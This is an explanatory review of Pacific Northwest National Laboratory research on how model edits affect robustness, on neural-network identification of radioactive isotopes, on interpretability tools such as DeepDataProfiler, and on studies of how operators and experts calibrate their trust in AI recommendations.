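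The researchers edited two ImageNet classifiers, a VGG16 and a Vision Transformer, and the image-and-text model CLIP. They created 136 editing tasks by repainting one of 17 picture elements in one of 8 styles, such as a mountain in autumn colours. For CLIP, they used three tasks on which the original model did poorly: reading handwritten digits (MNIST), reading house numbers (SVHN) and estimating distances in driving scenes (KITTI). They simulated distribution shift mainly with blur, weather effects and other corruptions, and also tested CLIP on drawings and paintings of ImageNet objects.

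Edits nearly always reduced robustness, and the paper gives the amounts in graphs. The original task penalty is the stronger evidence because it compares the model before and after the edit, although it also includes any accuracy the model lost on clean images. The editing task penalty does not use the unedited model, and almost any classifier does worse on blurred pictures, so a negative value does not prove that the edit caused the weakness.

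Smaller changes to the network often did less damage. "Rewriting", an existing method that adds a low-rank matrix to one layer's weights, preserved more accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images than ordinary training of one layer did, at every strength of corruption. A low-rank matrix can be specified with far fewer numbers than it contains. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 8,192 numbers determine a rank-one change, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million.

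Brown and colleagues also proposed 1-layer interpolation. They train a single layer on the new task, which turns the original weights W into edited weights W′, and then use a blend of the two:

(1 − α)W + αW′

The model is unchanged at α = 0 and fully edited at α = 1. The owner tries values in between and chooses one that gives acceptable accuracy on both tasks. As α rose, CLIP generally became more accurate on the new task and less accurate on ImageNet. The trade-off curves bulged outwards, so an intermediate blend could keep more accuracy on both tasks than a straight-line trade-off would allow.

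On KITTI, editing one well-chosen layer preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than retraining the whole model, at every blend the researchers measured. On MNIST and SVHN, it did so only close to the full edit, and retraining the whole model better balanced performance on the new task and on clean ImageNet images. Editing some layers gave worse results on corrupted images than retraining the whole model, so a model's owner would have to test several layers.

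The paper discloses two flaws in its experiments. Some pictures used for the repainting tasks reappeared in corrupted form in the test set, which would tend to make the edited models look better than they are, though these pictures made up at most 1.04% of the ImageNet validation images. The researchers' version of rewriting also processed the data differently from the published one, and they had not yet established how much this affected the results.

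Later research has found similar and sometimes much greater damage in language models, which Brown and colleagues did not test. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), models became substantially worse at mathematical reasoning, sentiment analysis and logical inference after either of two existing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, was used to change thousands of facts at once. For *ManiEdit* (2026), researchers inserted passages of text one after another into a 7-billion-parameter model. After 100 edits, two existing methods had reduced its accuracy on three standard language tasks almost to zero.

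The number of edits after which a model breaks down varies widely. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), one model's score on the XSTest benchmark held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Newer editing methods do less damage. With the method in *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. This result comes from the method's own developers.

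*MedKIT* (2026), which compares ways to add knowledge to language models, supports the 2023 finding about smaller changes. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which make large changes to the weights, did the most harm outside the edited subject. Low-rank methods did much less harm, and retrieval, which looks up facts when needed without changing the weights, did none.

These studies mostly measured ordinary skills, not accuracy on corrupted inputs, but they give owners the same reason to retest the whole model after an edit. Testing only the edited behaviour can mislead. According to *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), stronger edits against toxic language often lowered measured toxicity while producing more garbled text, which toxicity classifiers typically fail to detect. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits, like adversarial attacks, can work by exploiting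 hidden shortcuts in a network, so an edit may change an answer without adding the knowledge behind it.

### Identifying radioactive material

PNNL has applied neural networks to the search for lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material in cities. A gamma-ray detector counts the rays that arrive at each energy, and the peaks in the resulting spectrum identify the isotope. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) compares three networks with an older method, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which describes each spectrum as a sum of templates.

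The better choice depended on how many false alarms the user would accept. At less than one an hour, the best network correctly identified 29.5% of the sources and NMF 26.3%. At less than one every eight hours, the network identified 13.9% and NMF 20.3%. Under the one-an-hour limit, the network was better on nuclear material (31.2% against 21.2%) but worse on industrial sources (39.4% against 57.6%).

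The training and test runs all came from the same simulated dataset, so these figures do not show how well either method would work on a real street.

In two related studies, PNNL researchers trained networks on simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on real spectra from handheld detectors, some taken through steel, lead or polyethylene shielding. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) retrained the simulation-trained network on 64 labelled measurements. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) used unlabelled measurements, which are much easier to collect. The table gives results for a lanthanum bromide detector. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

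| Study | Training data | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalor and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated only | 74.5% | 0.239 |
| Lalor and colleagues, 2024 | 64 labelled measurements only | 79.5% | 0.071 |
| Lalor and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated, then 64 labelled measurements | 95.5% | 0.027 |
| Lalor and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated only | 75.4% | 0.218 |
| Lalor and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated, plus unlabelled measurements | 90.4% | 0.044 |

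The networks trained only on simulations were wrong about a quarter of the time, and their confidence scores gave little indication of it. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, their average confidence was about 97%.

To use the unlabelled measurements, the 2026 study added a penalty to the training loss. The layers before the last one convert each spectrum into a list of numbers, its features. The penalty, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares the features of simulated spectra (s) with those of measured ones (t), using a function k that scores how similar two lists are:

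MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

The added loss term is near zero when the features of real and simulated spectra have the same distribution, so training pushes the network to represent both kinds of spectra similarly. The ordinary loss keeps the network accurate on the simulated spectra, whose labels are known.

The researchers also masked sections of each spectrum to see which parts affected the prediction. For one potassium-40 spectrum, the network trained only on simulations relied on an X-ray peak produced by the detector itself. That network identified 17% of potassium-40 samples correctly, compared with 83% for the adapted network. In another example, the unadapted network mistook plutonium-239 for antimony-124 because of a peak that probably came from contamination or background.

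The measured spectra were easy to identify because each had a single isotope and a strong signal, and a network trained on 1,024 labelled measurements identified all of them. The 2026 method helped much less on a harder test, which used mixtures of up to 14 isotopes and two datasets simulated by different programs. It raised the score from 0.653 to 0.667, where 1 is perfect, while training directly on labelled data from the second program gave 0.895.

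The method also adapts a network to one detector and setting, so users would need new measurements and new testing for another. Lalor and colleagues have yet to test what happens when some isotopes are missing from the unlabelled measurements. This could easily happen in the field, where a routine collection of spectra may contain no plutonium. The penalty would still push the two sets of features to match, and could give measurements of a harmless isotope features similar to those of simulated plutonium.

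## Explaining models and helping people decide when to rely on them

Even a network that has passed its tests gives its user only an answer and perhaps a confidence score. Someone then has to decide whether to act on that answer, and people who make security decisions often want to know why the system reached it. PNNL has studied what these decision-makers need, with funding from the nonproliferation research office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that oversees nuclear weapons.

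*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes analysts who assess threats from fragments of intercepted messages, or from satellite images that look unusual but not clearly suspicious. It cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight. An AI system would give such a crew another source to weigh, with reasoning they could not follow.

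The people who build models also have to decide when to rely on them. For *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon (2023) interviewed data scientists at a national laboratory about how they become confident that a deep learning result is accurate. The paper lists gaining this confidence as one of the challenges of the job.

### Tracing a classification with DeepDataProfiler

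Under MARS, PNNL researchers built DeepDataProfiler to trace how an image classifier arrives at its answer. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (*DeepDataProfiler*, 2022) started from the network's parameters and looked for meaning afterwards, whereas some other methods start with concepts chosen by experts. They chose this order because a network may rely on something that no expert thought to check.

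The method builds a "profile graph" for each image:

1. Run the image through the trained network and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes.
2. In each layer, select the most influential neurons, for example those whose activations exceed a threshold.
3. Break each selected neuron's value into its parts. Before the activation function, the value is a sum of terms, each one a weight multiplied by an activation from the layer before.
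4. Sort the terms from largest to smallest and keep the top contributors.
5. Link each contributor to the neuron, with a weight that reflects its share of the total.

If a neuron's terms are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 90% of the total, the profile keeps the first two, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3. The researchers can also treat a whole channel (the output of one filter) or one position in the image as a single neuron. Choosing the cut-off takes judgement, because a profile with too many neurons looks like the whole network, and with too few, the profiles of different images look alike.

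The researchers measured the similarity of two profiles by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. They combined the profiles for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and grouped the categories by this score. Three groups emerged, roughly objects, mammals and other animals. Within these, animals were grouped by species, and objects by features and context. The profiles therefore contain information about what the network distinguishes, but almost any record of its activations might produce similar groups, because the network had already learned to tell a dog from a truck.

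The researchers had also hoped that topology, which describes a graph by features such as its loops, would help explain the network's decisions. It did not, and in the second year they turned from individual neurons to the weights of each layer. They arranged a layer's weights as a matrix W and applied the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the layer's effect on a patch of input x as

Wx = σ_1(v_1 · x)u_1 + σ_2(v_2 · x)u_2 + …

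Each v_i is a pattern that the layer responds to, u_i is the direction of its response, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of that response. In one layer of a small digit classifier, the singular values in the published diagram range from 5.27 to 1.6, so a match with the strongest pattern has about 3.3 times the effect of an equally good match with the weakest pattern shown. The researchers then used a hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two items, to record which patterns mattered for which classes.

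Researchers used feature visualization to find out what a pattern looks like. In this method, a computer repeatedly changes an image to strengthen a chosen response in the model. The resulting pictures are often hard to interpret, partly because several unrelated features can activate the same neurons.

### A case from nuclear forensics

The way a plant processes uranium affects the surface of the particles it produces. Forensic analysts photograph the particles with an electron microscope and try to infer the production route, a clue to the material's origin. Praggastis and colleagues examined two existing neural networks that infer the route from such images. PNNL lists a talk on the work at a March 2022 workshop on AI for international nuclear safeguards.

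One network, MISO, was trained on labelled images at four magnifications. Praggastis and colleagues found a pattern in it that helped to identify uranium dioxide made from sodium diuranate. In later layers, this pattern corresponded to the empty space in the image. Forensic scientists had already suspected that empty space was informative, but the researchers warn that particles in real samples will probably be more spread out, which will make the pattern useless.

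A good test score can hide this kind of shortcut, but an expert can see at once why it might fail. An obvious test would be to photograph the same materials with the particles spread out and measure how far accuracy falls. The researchers call their MISO results exploratory and do not report such a test.

The other network first learned to reconstruct images without labels, and a simple classifier then used what it had learned. This network relied heavily on texture, whereas MISO used large-scale shapes, so an analyst with access to both might learn something when they disagree.

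### Whether the explanations match the causes

None of this establishes that the features caused the classifications. The links in a profile come from the network's actual calculations, but a large contribution to an active neuron does not prove that the final answer depended on that neuron. The usual check is ablation, in which researchers set the neurons in the profile to zero, rerun the images, and see whether the answer changes more often than when they zero the same number of other neurons. The final report by Praggastis and colleagues describes no ablation or similar intervention.

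One argument is that feature visualization can establish causal understanding, because the optimization produces every part of the picture. This is a fair argument about what makes a neuron respond, but it doesn't establish what the rest of the network does with that response.

The sorting step can also hide causes. If a neuron's terms are 6, 3 and −5, its value is their sum, 4, and the −5 affects it more than the 3 does. A profile of individual neurons that keeps only the most positive terms would leave out the −5.

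Praggastis and colleagues criticise saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, because some look much the same when the network's weights are random. The same check could be applied to profiles, but the final report does not include it. The researchers rate the method's technology readiness between 3 and 4 on a nine-point scale. This is more modest than PNNL's description on the project page, which credits the method with "providing both interpretability and trustworthiness".

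Other PNNL researchers have applied general-purpose explanation methods to the grid. In *Interpretability, Explainability and Trust Metrics in Anomaly Detection Method*, Wang, Chen and Mahapatra (2025) compared two such methods on a model that detects and classifies anomalies in sensor data. One was a global surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original model's overall behavior. The other was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They concluded that SHAP's detail complements the surrogate's overview. The question about causes applies here too, since a surrogate can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently.

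### ARES and the origin of a result

ARES (Assurance of Reasoning Enabled Systems), a MARS project under Andres Marquez, aimed to build trust in AI results by tracing the data and processing behind them. PNNL describes a proposal to do this at several levels of detail and with little extra computation. The system would "fingerprint" results as it produced them and support watermarking and checks on integrity and security.

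The project page does not specify a design. One common way to make a fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. An analyst could store hashes of the input, the model and the result, and later confirm that nobody had swapped or edited any of the three. Such a record would help with the requirement to requalify a system after every change, because it would reveal changes. It could not show whether the original answer was right or why the model gave it.

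The page gives no results, and PNNL's list of published papers for MARS includes none on ARES. The proposal therefore shows what the laboratory considered worth building, but not whether it produced a working system.

### One engineer and a recommendation tool

An explanation or a record helps only if it improves what people do. In 2022 PNNL researchers tested for this kind of improvement with ACAT, a contingency analysis tool that uses a neural network to recommend corrective actions. In contingency analysis, grid operators work out what would happen if a line, transformer or other piece of equipment failed, and how to prevent the resulting problems.

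*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson, et al., 2022) and *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson, et al., 2022) appear to describe the same experiment. Its only participant was a power system research engineer with a doctorate and experience at several utilities. The researchers attribute the sample size to COVID restrictions and the time the study required.

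After training, the engineer worked through seven scenarios, with and without ACAT, on a simulated network in PNNL's replica control room. He always had an operations manual and could ignore ACAT's advice. The researchers measured his speed, the problems left on the grid, and an "action penalty" that rose the more he changed the system. They also recorded his heart rate, asked him about trust and workload after each trial, and interviewed him.

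The table compares his first run without ACAT with his run with it. Times are in seconds.

| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) | 2 | 1 |
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy: overloads after losing a line | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
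| Medium: overload after losing a transformer | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse after losing a line | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Medium: voltage collapse after losing a transformer | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, but in three of those he used ACAT first and could draw on that experience when he repeated the scenario without it. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on speed. He usually left no problems on the grid, with or without ACAT.

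Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped in the transformer overload scenario, where the action penalty fell by half. Practice may account for some of that drop, since the participant had already solved the scenario once, and another run without ACAT scored 285. He also avoided using ACAT in many of the trials where it was available, so even a clear difference between trials with and without it would not have shown how good its advice was.

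The interview was more informative. The engineer said interpreting ACAT's recommendations took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended cutting customers' power too often. Operators cut power only as a last resort, and the engineer resolved every scenario without doing so.

His trust in ACAT was correspondingly low. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every measure, with averages of 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.00 to 3.33 for the manual. In the first scenario, he rated ACAT's reliability and competence about as highly as the manual's, but his ratings of ACAT on both soon dropped.

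The researchers treat this distrust partly as an obstacle to adoption, but it may have been justified. Calibrated trust means relying on a system in proportion to its reliability. The study did not independently score ACAT's recommendations, so nobody can tell whether 2 out of 5 was too low. In the conference paper, they suggest that transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also consider improving the tool's performance. They planned a larger study with several engineers.

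### More reliance without better decisions

The opposite error, trusting too much, is harder to notice because everything seems to run smoothly. For example, a classifier that chooses between two answers might be right in 85 cases out of 100. An operator who overrules it in 10 cases, 8 of them rightly, gets 91 correct answers. If a persuasive explanation leads the operator to accept every answer, reliance rises from 90% to 100% and accuracy falls from 91% to 85%. Researchers surveying users might still judge the explanation a success because trust went up.

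Research reviewed by Dreslin and Baweja suggests this concern is realistic, although the evidence is mixed. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) found that people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that novices who received information about a model's uncertainty reported slowing down and thinking more analytically, which reduced overreliance. In an experiment by Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), a visual display of uncertainty increased trust for 58% of the participants who started with a negative view of AI, which is an improvement only if they had trusted the system too little before.

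PNNL's main approach under MARS was to have a human expert supply the confidence score. On the project page, PNNL argues that a model's own scores may be too inaccurate and opaque to guide users. An expert would study where the model fails, then give each classification a score and a short explanation in operators' terms.

In *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022) tested expert-derived confidence scores on a classifier that is about 85% reliable at distinguishing generator failures from other disturbances on the eastern US grid. One power systems expert studied 62 events, knowing which ones the classifier had got wrong, and sorted them into groups. He concluded that false alarms were associated with spikes, bumps and distortion in the signal. He then looked at 62 new events, 14 of which the classifier had misclassified, and estimated for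 each how likely the classifier was to be right.

| Score | Did it predict whether the classifier was right? |
|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Expert's confidence | No (p = 0.29) |
| Average of the two | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence of a novice, the project's leader | No (p = 0.55) |
| Average of novice and classifier | Yes (p = 0.002) |

The classifier tended to be right slightly less often when the expert was more confident in it. Fallon and colleagues acknowledge that studying the classifier's errors had not taught him where it fails. They consider the average of the two scores the best predictor because it has the smallest p-value. But a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if a score had no predictive power, not how well the score predicts. With only 14 errors, the difference between p-values of 0.002 and less than 0.001 is weak evidence that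 the average predicts better. They had not yet worked out why adding the expert's ratings would help.

His explanations illustrate the objection. For one event he gave a confidence of 0.6 because the classifier had been right on only three of five similar events with a large spike. Scores based on this sort of reasoning did not predict the errors, though an operator might well find it convincing because it sounds careful and specific.

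PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023), a news release about results that Fallon and Yin presented at a conference that year, makes a much stronger claim. It reports that people predicted the system's performance more accurately, and that in some analyses the accuracy of the confidence score doubled when a human provided it. The release does not give the figures behind the doubling, but it cites the same number of events and the same 85% reliability as the 2022 report, in which the expert alone did worse than the classifier.

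The 2022 experiment also did not have operators, whom the scores are meant to help, use them to make decisions. For the following year, Fallon and colleagues planned to recruit more experts, test them with feedback until they could predict the classifier's errors, and then study whether the explanations helped users predict those errors too.

Dreslin and Baweja's 2025 paper describes the design of a study on the same problem for foundation models, but has no results. The study was still under ethics review when the paper was published. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about handling uncertainty in their work, then get their reactions to model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways.

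Interviews can reveal that a format is confusing, or that analysts and engineers use a word such as "uncertain" differently. Because people may prefer a display that misleads them, interviews cannot show which format leads to better decisions. Dreslin and Baweja suggest testing this later in a controlled experiment, measuring trust, reliance and the accuracy of decisions separately for each format.
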